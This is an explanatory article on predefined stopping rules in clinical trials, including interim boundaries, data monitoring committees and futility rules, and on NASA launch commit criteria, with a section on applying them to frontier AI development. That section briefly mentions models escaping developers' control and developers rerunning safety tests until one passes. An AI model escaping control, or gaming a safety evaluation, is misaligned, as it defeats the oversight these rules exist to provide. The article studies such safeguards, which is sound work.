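# Predefined Stopping Rules in Clinical Trials and Launch Commit Criteria as Models for AI Development

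## What a predefined stopping rule is and why it is written in advance

A predefined stopping rule is a condition, written before work begins, under which the people doing the work will halt it, pause it or not start it. Medical researchers write such rules for clinical trials, the experiments that test treatments on patients. NASA, the US space agency, writes them for rocket launches and calls them launch commit criteria, all of which must be met for a countdown to continue to liftoff. Several companies that build advanced AI systems have published stopping conditions too, and medicine and spaceflight are the obvious places to learn how such conditions work and where they fail.

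The TGC-fast trial, which Gunst, Mebis and colleagues (2022) describe in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, had a predefined stopping rule. Belgian hospitals gave one group of intensive-care patients enough insulin to hold their blood sugar in the normal fasting range, and gave another group insulin only when their blood sugar rose well above it. Three earlier trials in Leuven had found that tight control reduced deaths, but a larger trial across many hospitals had found that it increased them. So the investigators committed in advance to having an independent committee compare deaths in hospital once half of the planned 9,230 patients had entered. If the difference crossed a set limit and showed clear harm from tight control, the committee would consider advising them to stop recruiting.

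The launch rule is shorter. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria*, written for a crewed test flight of the Space Launch System rocket, include the line "Do not launch through precipitation", with no exception. The National Academies reprint a similar Space Shuttle rule and its rationale, which was to protect the tiles that shielded the craft from heat.

### The six parts of a rule

Both rules have the same six parts. Two terms help in reading the trial's version. A data monitoring committee (DMC) is an independent group that sees a trial's results as they accumulate, including which patients received which treatment, and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two treatments were equally good, so a small P value is evidence of a real difference.

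| Part | TGC-fast trial | Artemis II precipitation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Deaths in hospital, first as a raw comparison, then with an adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival | Precipitation in the rocket's path |
| Limit | P below 0.017 on both comparisons | Any precipitation |
| Times of checking | Once, at half of planned enrolment, plus emergency meetings on request | Continuous weather watch up to liftoff |
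| Who decides | The DMC advises, the trial's steering committee decides | Weather teams apply the written criteria; the launch director judges hazards that the criteria omit |
| Action | Stop recruiting patients | Do not launch |
| Route for overriding | The steering committee may refuse the advice, but the ethics committee then hears of it and the DMC meets again | No exception in the text, though several lightning and cloud rules have "unless" clauses |

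The limit can take different forms, such as a percentage or a P value. *Lung UltrasouNd Guided surfactant therapy in preterm infants* used percentages, including a death rate above 40%, to be checked after 334 infants had enrolled. A percentage is easier for an outsider to interpret than a P value, but it doesn't account for how much of the result might be luck, as a P value does.

The limit also depends on which mistake people would rather make. In *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*, a trial in sub-Saharan Africa and south Asia, a monitoring board reviewed safety every three months and judged deaths at the 0.05 level. To stop early because a treatment was working, the investigators required a P value of 0.00005 at the first planned look, a threshold a thousand times stricter. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees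 in Clinical Trials* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration also recommends that a committee usually require less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, while acknowledging that this leads to more false alarms.

A check matters most just before a step that is hard to undo. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes such checks in the Moon missions, called "go/no-go" points. At each one, controllers assessed the spacecraft and crew, then decided whether to commit them to the next phase, which was usually more dangerous than the last. After a "no-go", the mission switched to an alternative plan or ended.

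The last three parts make "stopping rule" a looser term than it sounds. When deaths in the TGC-fast trial cross the limit, the trial does not stop automatically. A statistician compares the groups without knowing which received which treatment. The committee learns which group had more deaths only if both the raw and the adjusted figures cross the limit, and only then considers what to advise. The committee ultimately advised the investigators to continue. An ethics committee did halt the trial once, from March to June 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, for reasons unrelated to the limit on deaths. NASA likewise supplements its written rules with judgment by leaving the launch director to assess any weather hazard that its list omits.

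### Why people write the rule early

One reason to write the rule in advance is that repeated testing raises the risk of a false finding. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and investigators agree to announce a difference if P falls below 0.05. If they test once, at the end, they will wrongly announce a difference in 5% of such trials. If they also test along the way, and stop as soon as any test succeeds, each additional test raises that error rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives rates of 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited tests, a false finding becomes certain. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same figures for two and five tests.

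Pocock analysed a real trial comparing two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma as though the investigators had planned to look at the data five times. At the third look, tumours had shrunk in 45% of patients on one combination and 47% on the other, a negligible difference. By the fifth look, the figures were 34% and 53%, and P had dropped below 0.05. That would have been statistically significant if the investigators had planned only a single test at that point. With five planned looks, however, keeping the overall error rate at 5% requires a P value of about 0.016 or lower at any one look, and the fifth look did not meet that threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

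The same data can therefore support a claim under one plan but not under another, so someone who sees the data before choosing a plan can get either answer. For this reason, the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that investigators set out how they will adjust for repeated looks at the data in the protocol, the document that fixes the trial's design. Investigators have not always planned this way. When Pocock and colleagues surveyed a sample of cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 investigators had already looked at interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

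Another reason to write the rule in advance is that the money, time and hope people have put into a project can bias their decision about whether to stop. A sunk cost is money or effort that no decision can now recover. It should not affect what people do next, but someone who has spent years on a project and has a deadline close has a strong incentive to decide that an unfavorable result does not count. Writing the rule early lets people argue about what should count before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt.

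The evidence for this reason is less clear-cut than Pocock's table. In its guidance, the FDA assumes this pull exists without measuring it, and recommends safeguards. Committee members should have no continuing financial tie to the trial's commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. The agency also treats belief as a source of bias, so people known to hold strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The committee should agree its charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Pocock thought it unrealistic to expect investigators to stop on a significance test alone, since their "degree of enthusiasm for the trial" would also affect the decision. He wanted the statistical evidence to be a primary factor in a decision that would stay subjective.

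These pressures remain even when rules are written early, as one episode from Apollo 11 illustrates. Planners found that for some landing sites the ground would lose data from the lunar module, which carried the astronauts to the surface, between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Contractors proposed several remedies, but the programme office, already concerned about weight, schedule and cost long before launch day, refused to change the module's hardware or software. The crew thought voice contact was enough for safety, while the flight controllers thought all communications were mandatory. Starting early gave them time to test these opinions. Simulations persuaded the participants that controllers did not strictly need constant data, but did need adequate data for each decision to continue the descent. The crew agreed to turn the craft if necessary to keep contact.

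A rule written before the event can still be revised as people learn more, which bears on the objection that people who write a rule early write it when they know least. Apollo teams tried their rules in simulations, found some wrong and others impossible to carry out for lack of time or data, and rewrote them until liftoff. Such revisions do not carry the risk of revisions made after an alarm, because the people making them do not yet know which decision the new wording will produce.

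The third reason is speed. Keyser writes of moments in flight when controllers had no time to review possible actions, "only time to respond", and he warns that a delay caused by doubt over who has authority can be as disastrous as the wrong action. With the finished Apollo 11 rule on lost data, controllers did not have to work out during the descent which of two opposite responses was right. If all data from the lunar module disappeared early in the powered descent, the crew were to abort and dock with the command module as soon as possible, but if this happened after "low gate", a point near the end of the descent, they were to continue and land.

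By Keyser's count, about 80% of the problems that arose in flight during Apollo, large and small, already had a written response. For the rest, controllers worked out a response from the logic behind the rules. Keyser considered this workable but less desirable, because they had no time to check the response in simulation. The 80% figure is evidence that engineers who know a machine well can foresee most of what will go wrong with it, but it does not measure how many of the Apollo problems would have ended badly without the rules. Speed matters much less in medicine, where a committee can usually take days over its advice, so the main reasons for writing a trial's stopping rule in advance are the other two.

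### What AI developers would be stopping

Frontier AI development is work on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numerical values. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting those values, at first mostly to make the model better at predicting text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the values to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No programmer writes the resulting abilities line by line, so developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it.

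A company often starts using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Staff may have it write code or run experiments for its successor, sometimes with tools that let it act without a person approving each step. If the company later releases the model, it can offer it as a service, which it can restrict or switch off, or publish the model's weights (its numerical values) for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. A developer could therefore place a go/no-go point before a training run, during it, before internal use or before release. A rule that covers only release does not govern training or internal use.

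In their published safety policies, these developers name the catastrophes they fear. A model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on systems that a society depends on. It might also escape its developers' control, which is a greater concern if AI systems take over much of the research that produces the next ones. Most of the policies tie added safeguards, or a halt, to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer defined in advance.

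All three reasons for deciding early seem to apply to AI development. Training runs are expensive and rivals are close, so developers have a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. AI systems that act through software can do a great deal before a committee has met. Repeated looks can also mislead in safety testing, by making a dangerous system appear safe. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability four times out of five, and the attempts are independent. A developer who reruns the test until the result is clean has about a two-in-three chance of getting one within five attempts, even though the ability is present. A rule that fixes the number of attempts and what counts as a pass prevents the developer from doing this.

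The first of the six parts, the quantity measured, is the difficult one for AI developers. Trial investigators can count hospital deaths and compare them between two groups, and launch teams can observe rain in a flight path. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that developers describe, so developers have no past cases from which to learn the warning signs and no agreed measure of how near they are to one.

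Clinical trials face a mild form of this problem. In the CAMERA2 trial of antibiotics for a dangerous bloodstream infection, the most important outcome was death, but detecting a worthwhile reduction in deaths would have taken more than 2,000 patients. The investigators planned for 440, so they used a combined measure that counted death together with bacteria that persisted in the blood or came back. Doctors had seen many patients die of this infection, so they had reason to believe that lingering bacteria were a bad sign. An AI developer who uses a test score as a stand-in for harm has no such record to check it against. The central question is whether AI developers can adopt predefined stopping rules at all when no one has observed the harm or agreed on how to measure it.

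## How interim stopping boundaries in clinical trials are calculated

An interim analysis is a planned look at a trial's results before the trial is complete. A stopping boundary is the value that the test statistic must cross at that analysis to justify stopping early. Statisticians set the boundary so that the chance of a false finding over all the looks combined stays at a chosen level, usually 5%.

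The statistic is usually z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly the difference that luck alone tends to produce). *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains that if two treatments are equally good, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials. A single test at the 5% level therefore uses 1.96 as its cut-off.

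In a hypothetical trial of 2,000 patients, half receive a new drug, half receive usual care, and investigators count deaths. Halfway through, with 500 patients in each group, 100 have died on usual care and 72 on the drug. The death rates are 20% and 14.4%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so z is 2.35. The P value is 0.019, which would count as significant if the investigators had planned only this one test.

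A z above 1.96 is weaker evidence if the investigators planned several looks at the data. Pocock calculated that five looks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. Five tests on separate sets of patients would raise it to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Repeated looks raise it less because each look includes the patients from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. The chance still rises because z fluctuates, especially when there are few patients, and an investigator who stops the first time z passes 1.96 will miss any later fall below it.

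Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. About 41% of the way through, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, out of 143 patients each (P = 0.042). At the end the gap was still 16 successes, but with many more patients enrolled, this was a difference of only 4.5 percentage points (P = 0.212). An investigator using the ordinary 5% test would have stopped even earlier, 20% of the way through, and wrongly concluded that the treatments differed.

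Abraham Wald's sequential test, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, checks the data repeatedly as observations arrive until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses. It never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test might never end if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Pocock objected to continuous testing on more practical grounds, because cancer outcomes take months or years to appear and trial organisers are too busy to watch the data constantly. He instead proposed a "group sequential" design, with a small number of evenly spaced looks at the data, each timed for a meeting of the organisers.

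### Three boundaries for five looks

Statisticians measure a trial's progress by the information fraction, t, which is the amount of outcome data collected so far divided by the total planned. Depending on the trial, this data is counted in patients or events. *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*, a trial protocol, plans for about 66 events, so its halfway interim analysis (t = 0.5) comes after about 33 events, regardless of how many patients have enrolled.

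The three best-known boundaries all limit the overall error rate to about 5%, but they differ in how easily a trial can stop early. These are the values of z that each requires, in either direction, for five evenly spaced looks:

| Look | t | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.29 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.29 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
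| 4 | 0.8 | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 (final) | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. In his lymphoma example, it is a P value of about 0.016. This makes early stopping relatively easy but the final test strict. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the test statistic starts very high and falls with each look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives its formula as a constant divided by the square root of the fraction of planned information collected so far. For five looks the constant is about 2.04, so the cut-off at the first look is 2.04/√0.2 = 4.56.

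If 17.5% of all patients die in the invented trial, the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops it when the groups differ by roughly 35 deaths at any look. Pocock's rule requires a gap of about 18 deaths at the first look and 41 at the last. Among the first 400 patients, a gap of 18 is much more likely to occur by chance than a gap of 35, so many statisticians prefer O'Brien–Fleming when they don't want a trial to end on early results.

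Both methods originally assumed that investigators fix the number of looks in advance and space them equally, although Pocock found that small departures from equal spacing made little difference. The Haybittle–Peto rule is simpler and assumes less, using a P value threshold of 0.001 at every interim look and the usual 0.05 at the end. Four interim looks at that level can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 5% error rate, so the statistician can ignore the increase. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* tested this in simulated three-stage trials. Adding the Haybittle–Peto rule raised the one-sided error rate from 2.24% to 2.25%. Loosening the threshold at the second look to a one-sided P of 0.01 raised it to 2.42%.

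The choice between O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock boundaries can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a finished trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as though the investigators had planned interim looks. It used hazard ratios, which compare how fast patients in two groups relapse or die, with values below 1 favouring the new treatment. At the second look, two-thirds of the way through an O'Brien–Fleming-type plan, the ratio was 0.87. This was just below the limit of 0.88 for stopping the trial as unpromising, so it would have continued. A Pocock-type plan needed more patients, so its second look came later. The ratio was then 0.88, above that plan's limit of 0.85, and the trial would have stopped.

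Pocock-type plans also tend to need larger trials, because the stricter final test makes a real effect harder to confirm. In the myeloma reanalysis, the Pocock-type plan required 838 patients and the other plan required 702. O'Brien–Fleming looks add less to the sample size. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one such look raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519.

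### Spending the error rate

Equal spacing between looks is hard to achieve when committee members have other jobs and patients enrol at unpredictable rates. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement by introducing a spending function, α(t), which gives the total chance of a false positive allowed by information fraction t. It rises from zero at the start of the trial to the full permitted chance at t = 1. At each look, the statistician calculates how much α(t) has risen since the last look and sets the cut-off so that, if the treatments are equal, the chance of first crossing it at this look equals that increase.

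The usual O'Brien–Fleming-type function, for a one-sided error of 0.025 (a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new drug), is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, one that follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. The number 2.241 makes the function equal 0.025 at t = 1. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* also gives a Pocock-type function, α ln[1 + (e − 1)t], where α is the full budget. The two release the budget at very different speeds:

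| t | O'Brien–Fleming-type: total spent | Pocock-type: total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000007 | 0.0089 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |
| 0.75 | 0.0097 | 0.0207 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Suppose the invented trial uses the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, with one analysis halfway through and one at the end. At t = 0.5, 2.241/√0.5 is 3.17, and the function gives about 0.0015. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.96 with that probability, so the first boundary is 2.96.

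Now take two versions of the trial, each with 500 patients per group and 100 deaths on usual care at the first look:

- In trial A, 64 patients on the drug have died. The difference is 7.2 percentage points, its standard error is about 2.3, and z is 3.07. The result crosses the boundary, and the trial can stop.
- In trial B, 72 patients on the drug have died, as in the earlier example. Here z is 2.35, so the trial goes on, even though an ordinary test would have given P = 0.019.

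Trial B has 0.025 − 0.0015 = 0.0235 of its false-positive probability left for the final analysis. The final boundary is set so that, if the treatments are equally effective, the trial has a 2.35% chance of crossing it after staying below 2.96 at halfway. The results at the two looks are correlated because half the patients in the second were also in the first. A computer calculation that accounts for this gives a boundary of 1.97, barely stricter than the 1.96 used in a trial with no interim look. The stomach-cancer protocol has the same two-look design and states its limits as two-sided P values of 0.003 and 0.049.

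Suppose trial B ends with 200 deaths on usual care and 168 on the drug. Then z is 1.85, and the trial has not shown that the drug works. Nearly all the apparent benefit came from the first thousand patients. Among the second thousand, 100 died on usual care and 96 on the drug. An investigator who had used the ordinary cut-off and stopped the trial halfway would have reported 5.6 fewer deaths per hundred patients.

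If the committee meets late, at t = 0.53, the statistician puts 0.53 into the formula and gets a boundary of about 2.87. The committee can also add looks. *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial* (Hansen, Pellicer and colleagues, 2019) schedules one look after a third of the infants have entered a trial of brain-oxygen monitoring and leaves the timing of any others entirely to the monitoring committee. But the error guarantee assumes that the timing of a look does not depend on the results, so a committee weakens the guarantee if it schedules an extra look because z is close to the boundary.

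### Stopping because the trial will probably fail

A trial may also stop for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far. To calculate it, the statistician has to assume how patients who have not yet enrolled will respond, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

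In a third version of the trial, 100 patients on usual care and 95 on the drug have died by halfway. The investigators had hoped that the drug would cut deaths from 20% to 15%. If it has that effect in the remaining patients, the trial's chance of success is a little under 40%. If the remaining patients instead follow the trend so far, the chance is about 2%, and if the drug has no effect in them, it is about 1%.

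Ciolino and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the usual threshold below which a trial is futile. By that standard, this trial should continue under the first assumption and stop under either of the others. Assuming the effect originally hoped for is too optimistic when a drug is failing, since the results from the first thousand patients are already evidence against it. Assuming the current trend will continue can be too pessimistic early on, when z is unstable. Investigators should therefore choose the assumption before they see any results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) includes stopping guidelines and a statement of who will make the final decision to stop in its minimum contents for a trial protocol.

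A futility rule can also use P values directly. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, planned to enroll 1,400 patients and have four interim looks. Ciolino and colleagues list its futility limits as P values of at least 0.949, 0.896, 0.652 and 0.293. At the first look, stopping would have been justified only if the groups' results were almost identical, but by the fourth a moderately weak result was enough. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. Outcomes were good for 20.5% of patients with intensive control and 21.6% with standard control.

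SHINE's futility rule was non-binding, so the people in charge could have continued the trial after it crossed the futility boundary. A binding rule would have required them to stop. Stopping for futility ends a few trials that would otherwise have produced a false positive by chance, which lowers the false-positive rate below 5%. If the rule is binding, the statistician can therefore make the boundary for benefit slightly easier to cross, but the rate then rises above 5% if someone ignores the futility rule. With a non-binding rule, the statistician calculates the boundary for benefit as if the futility rule did not exist, so continuing cannot push the rate above 5%. Ciolino and colleagues recommend non-binding rules, mainly because they let decision-makers consider outside evidence and other outcomes. Hansen and colleagues ruled out stopping for futility altogether.

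A Ugandan trial is one example of this freedom in use. In *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, Okello, Orem and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing white cells from donated blood reduced deaths among cancer patients. Their boundaries for benefit were the same as those above, 2.96 at t = 0.5 and 2.36 at t = 0.75, and their futility limits were 0.33 and 1.29. The result crossed the futility limit at the second look, but they explain that the trial continued because the filtered blood was causing no extra harm, recruitment was quick, and the filters would otherwise have expired. The trial eventually found no significant difference, with 30-day death rates of 4.6% and 6.2%.

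Those reasons are sensible, although the filters did not affect whether the trial could answer its question. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, an online textbook chapter, warns that a sponsor may override a futility rule because it is reluctant to admit failure. It recommends that the sponsor record its reasons and recalculate the trial's chance of success. Okello and colleagues published their reasons, so readers can judge them.

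### Why harm usually needs less proof

The FDA recommendation to require less proof of harm than of benefit reflects the different consequences of wrongly stopping a trial for harm or for benefit. Stopping wrongly for benefit can put a useless treatment into wide use, and other investigators may then find it hard to justify a trial that withholds it. Stopping wrongly for harm can lose a useful treatment, but waiting for strong proof of harm means injuring more of the patients in the trial. Doctors can also decide to avoid a new drug because it seems unlikely to be better than the old one, without knowing that it is worse.

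The trial of care for young infants in sub-Saharan Africa and south Asia had asymmetric limits of this kind. If its P values were two-sided, they correspond to a z of 1.96 for deaths and about 4.06 for early success. Over five years, the board's three-monthly reviews would amount to 20 looks. With the lenient limit of 1.96, Pocock gives a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in that many looks, and about half of such alarms would point to harm. A board can tolerate that rate if it treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, but it would abandon many harmless treatments if it stopped automatically.

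Some trials have good reason to use the same limit in both directions. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial* (Morowitz, Katheria and colleagues, 2022) compares routine antibiotics with a placebo in very premature infants. Its protocol allows stopping at the first look if z passes 3.66 in either direction, and at the second if it passes 2.50. Antibiotics are the standard treatment, and doctors suspect harm both from giving them and from withholding them. Because the trial was not testing a new treatment, the investigators had less reason to set different limits for the two directions.

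The FDA also describes a situation in which it may make sense to require stronger evidence of harm than usual before stopping a trial. If a drug seems to be working but a worrying side effect is emerging, stopping at once could deprive patients of a treatment whose benefits outweigh its risks, so it may be worth waiting for a more precise estimate of the harm. A committee therefore has to see whether the treatment works in order to judge its safety, so even a safety check involves a look at the main result. Ciolino and colleagues suggest accounting for such looks by setting a very strict threshold for declaring benefit, such as P below 0.0001, so that they add almost nothing to the chance of a false positive.

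Not every harm fits a numerical limit. The EARLY trial tested atabecestat, a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear. It planned for 1,650 participants but ended after 557 because some had serious rises in liver enzymes. Investigators followed the participants for six months without the drug and confirmed that it had also worsened their cognition, more so at the higher dose. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* argues that decisions about harm should never depend on a significance threshold, because a committee might then feel obliged to wait while patients suffer. That argument is persuasive for an unexpected injury like the one in EARLY. But for deaths in a disease that often kills, a numerical limit still helps, because a committee reviewing individual cases could easily mistake a chance cluster of deaths for harm from the drug.

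### Why early stopping exaggerates benefits

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate that benefit, even with a well-designed boundary. Suppose the drug in the invented trial actually cuts deaths from 20% to 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points. To cross the boundary of 2.96 at halfway, the observed difference must be about 7 points or more, so every trial that stops there will overstate the benefit. About one in five trials would stop there, with an average observed difference of a little over 8 points.

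This bias arises because a drug with a modest effect can only cross the boundary early if patients on the drug happen to do unusually well, or those on usual care unusually badly. The bias is greater the earlier a trial stops, because there are fewer patients and the required difference is larger. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* recommends letting a committee continue a trial past the boundary when the result is implausibly good. Its example is a hazard ratio of 0.45 a quarter of the way through a trial, in a disease where previous treatments had achieved 0.75 to 0.85.

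Defenders of early stopping can argue that the bias comes from selecting the trials that stopped, and that trials that continue are biased in the opposite direction. In the invented example, trials that miss the boundary at halfway report an average of about 4.6 points at the end, slightly below the true effect of 5. A reviewer who averages all the trials, weighting each by its number of patients, gets 5. But a doctor who reads only a trial that stopped early will still tend to see an overestimate, and those trials are the most likely to make the news.

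The stronger argument for stopping early is that it can protect patients. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot, in people with severe strokes. It stopped after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, when the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure. The trial had enrolled 221 people by then, and continuing would have meant enrolling another 469, about half of whom would have gone without a treatment that seemed to prevent disability.

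Ciolino and colleagues note that the odds ratio changed little, to 2.28, when all 221 patients were included. But only 47 of those patients were new, too few to show whether the estimate would have shrunk over the full 690. The boundary was also lenient, allowing the trial to stop at a one-sided P of 0.0125 a quarter of the way through. The result corresponds to a z of about 2.9, but an O'Brien–Fleming-type function would have required about 4.33 at that point, so the trial would have continued. Thrombectomy may well be as effective as it looked, but the decision to stop depended on a boundary chosen before the first patient enrolled.

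### What the calculation needs

All of these boundaries depend on an event that investigators can count the same way in both groups and that happens enough times. In the Ugandan trial, the investigators expected about 25% of patients on ordinary blood to die within 30 days, so they planned to enroll 262 patients. Their assumptions implied about 46 deaths. They enrolled 277 patients, but the observed death rates imply only about 15 deaths. Although the trial met its enrollment target, it had far less information than planned, and Okello and colleagues acknowledge that it was probably too small to settle the question.

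The calculation also needs a comparison group. The FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of older people. Some will have one whatever drug they take, so investigators can detect an effect of the drug only by comparing rates between groups. A few injuries, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome, are so rare and so typical of drug reactions that one case can be enough to suggest the drug caused it. Without a comparison group, investigators sometimes use rates from past patients, but Ciolino and colleagues warn that the disease or its complications may have changed since then.

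Finally, a boundary requires a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the data would look like if there were no effect. In a trial, it is that the two treatments are equally good. Because investigators assign patients at random, the statistician can work out how often z would pass any given value by chance if it were true, and every boundary above comes from that calculation. A sequential test on an AI model's behaviour would need the same three ingredients, but the first is missing for a catastrophe that has never happened. If neither group has an event, the difference and its standard error are both zero, so z is undefined.

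## How data monitoring committees decide to stop, pause or continue a trial

To compare a trial's results with a stopping boundary, someone has to know which patients received which treatment. Investigators who knew this might change which patients they enrol or how they judge outcomes, which would bias the comparison. In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed that a formal committee of outsiders review the results, because they doubted that people close to a trial could judge its early results objectively.

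Data monitoring committees are now common but far from universal. US rules require one only for certain trials of emergency treatment that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite reviews that found a committee in 29% of trial protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada from 2000 to 2003, and in about 40% of trials registered in a large US database from 2007 to 2010.

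In late July 2026, the FDA website still listed the agency's 2024 guidance on how data monitoring committees should work as a draft that was not in effect, so it had not yet replaced the 2006 guidance.

### From appointment to recommendation

The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most members specialize in the disease or have experience running trials, and at least one should be a statistician. The FDA suggests also considering an ethicist for trials with unusually high risks.

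Because the sponsor chooses the people who will scrutinise its trial, it has to screen them for conflicts of interest. The FDA wants sponsors to consider whether a candidate has financial ties, holds strong opinions or already monitors a trial of a competing product. Very strict screening would exclude the researchers who know most, since they have usually worked with others in their field. The agency therefore accepts some contact between the committee and the trial's staff, but limits which data the staff see and which sessions they attend. Even after screening, a member who hopes for further appointments has a reason to avoid a reputation for stopping trials.

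The committee and sponsor then agree on a charter. It lists the questions the committee will consider, the recommendations it can make, the dates of its meetings, the grounds for calling extra meetings and the number of members who must attend. It should also state that the committee will not redesign the trial after seeing results by treatment group. If a heart drug appeared to reduce strokes but not deaths, a committee that knew this could turn a failing trial into a successful one by proposing to change the main outcome from deaths to strokes.

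An independent statistician who is not on the committee prepares the results. The FDA prefers someone from outside the sponsor who plays no part in decisions about the trial's design, but warns that this person needs to know the trial well enough to analyse it properly. The results are unsafe to circulate even when the treatments are labelled only "A" and "B". If one of the drugs often causes a rash, anyone who sees more rashes under "A" can guess that group A received it.

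Meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can join the committee to discuss recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data. Only the members and the statistician attend the closed session, where they compare the groups' outcomes. The FDA's recommended division of knowledge looks like this:

| Group | Sees outcomes by treatment group? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Yes | Recommends whether to continue, change or stop |
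| Independent statistician | Yes | Prepares and presents the results |
| Sponsor | No | Makes the final decision |
| Steering committee, if there is one | No | Oversees the trial and may receive the recommendation |
| Ethics committee | Generally no | Judges whether the risks to participants remain acceptable |
| Outcome assessment committee, if there is one | No | Decides whether each reported event meets the trial's definition |

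Most committee meetings end with a recommendation to continue as planned. If members see a problem, they can recommend ending the trial, lowering the dose, excluding patients at special risk or adding a warning to the consent form. They can also recommend suspending enrolment or treatment until someone resolves a specific uncertainty. When the committee recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide, so that if the trial continues, the people running it still know little about which treatment is ahead.

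### Who has the last word

The sponsor can reject the committee's advice, even advice to stop. It would struggle to do so quietly, because US rules require it to investigate whether a safety recommendation points to a harm that it must report to the FDA. The agency also asks sponsors to report all safety recommendations, even those about harms too mild to fall under the rules. Ethics committees should also be told about significant recommendations. These steps leave a written record that the sponsor would have to explain if patients later came to harm.

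Some sponsors keep more control than the FDA recommends. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reproduce part of the protocol for a Kenyan trial of a mosquito repellent as an example of clear reporting. The funder, the sponsor and the company SC Johnson could all see the interim data. The monitoring board could recommend stopping for safety, but the sponsor was responsible for any decision to stop because the repellent was working or failing. The protocol at least discloses this arrangement, so readers can take it into account when they interpret the results.

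The FDA (2026) is also testing whether it can see warning signs without waiting for sponsors to analyse and submit the data. In April it announced that two early-stage cancer trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, would report outcomes and safety signals to the agency in real time, under criteria agreed beforehand. This could speed up the response to an injury. In a large randomised trial, though, officials who saw outcomes by treatment group would know results that the committee keeps from the sponsor, so the agency would have to restrict access to them just as carefully.

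The THRIVE trial in the UK shows how much a protocol can leave to judgement. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* (Machin, Whittley et al., 2024) describes a plan to enrol 6,660 people having treatment for varicose veins. Some would receive drugs to prevent blood clots and others only compression, such as stockings. Halfway through, an independent statistician would compare the results with boundaries that the monitoring committee had approved before seeing any unblinded data. These boundaries are non-binding, so if the results cross one, the monitoring committee may recommend stopping but does not have to, and the steering committee may disagree with its recommendation.

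Machin and colleagues set no statistical criterion for stopping on safety grounds. The monitoring committee can decide to stop the trial at any time if it sees an excess of events that it considers avoidable harm, and the steering committee then endorses the decision. Their protocol does set numerical limits for recruitment. Fewer than 725 participants after nine months counts as "red", and more than 1,450 as "green".

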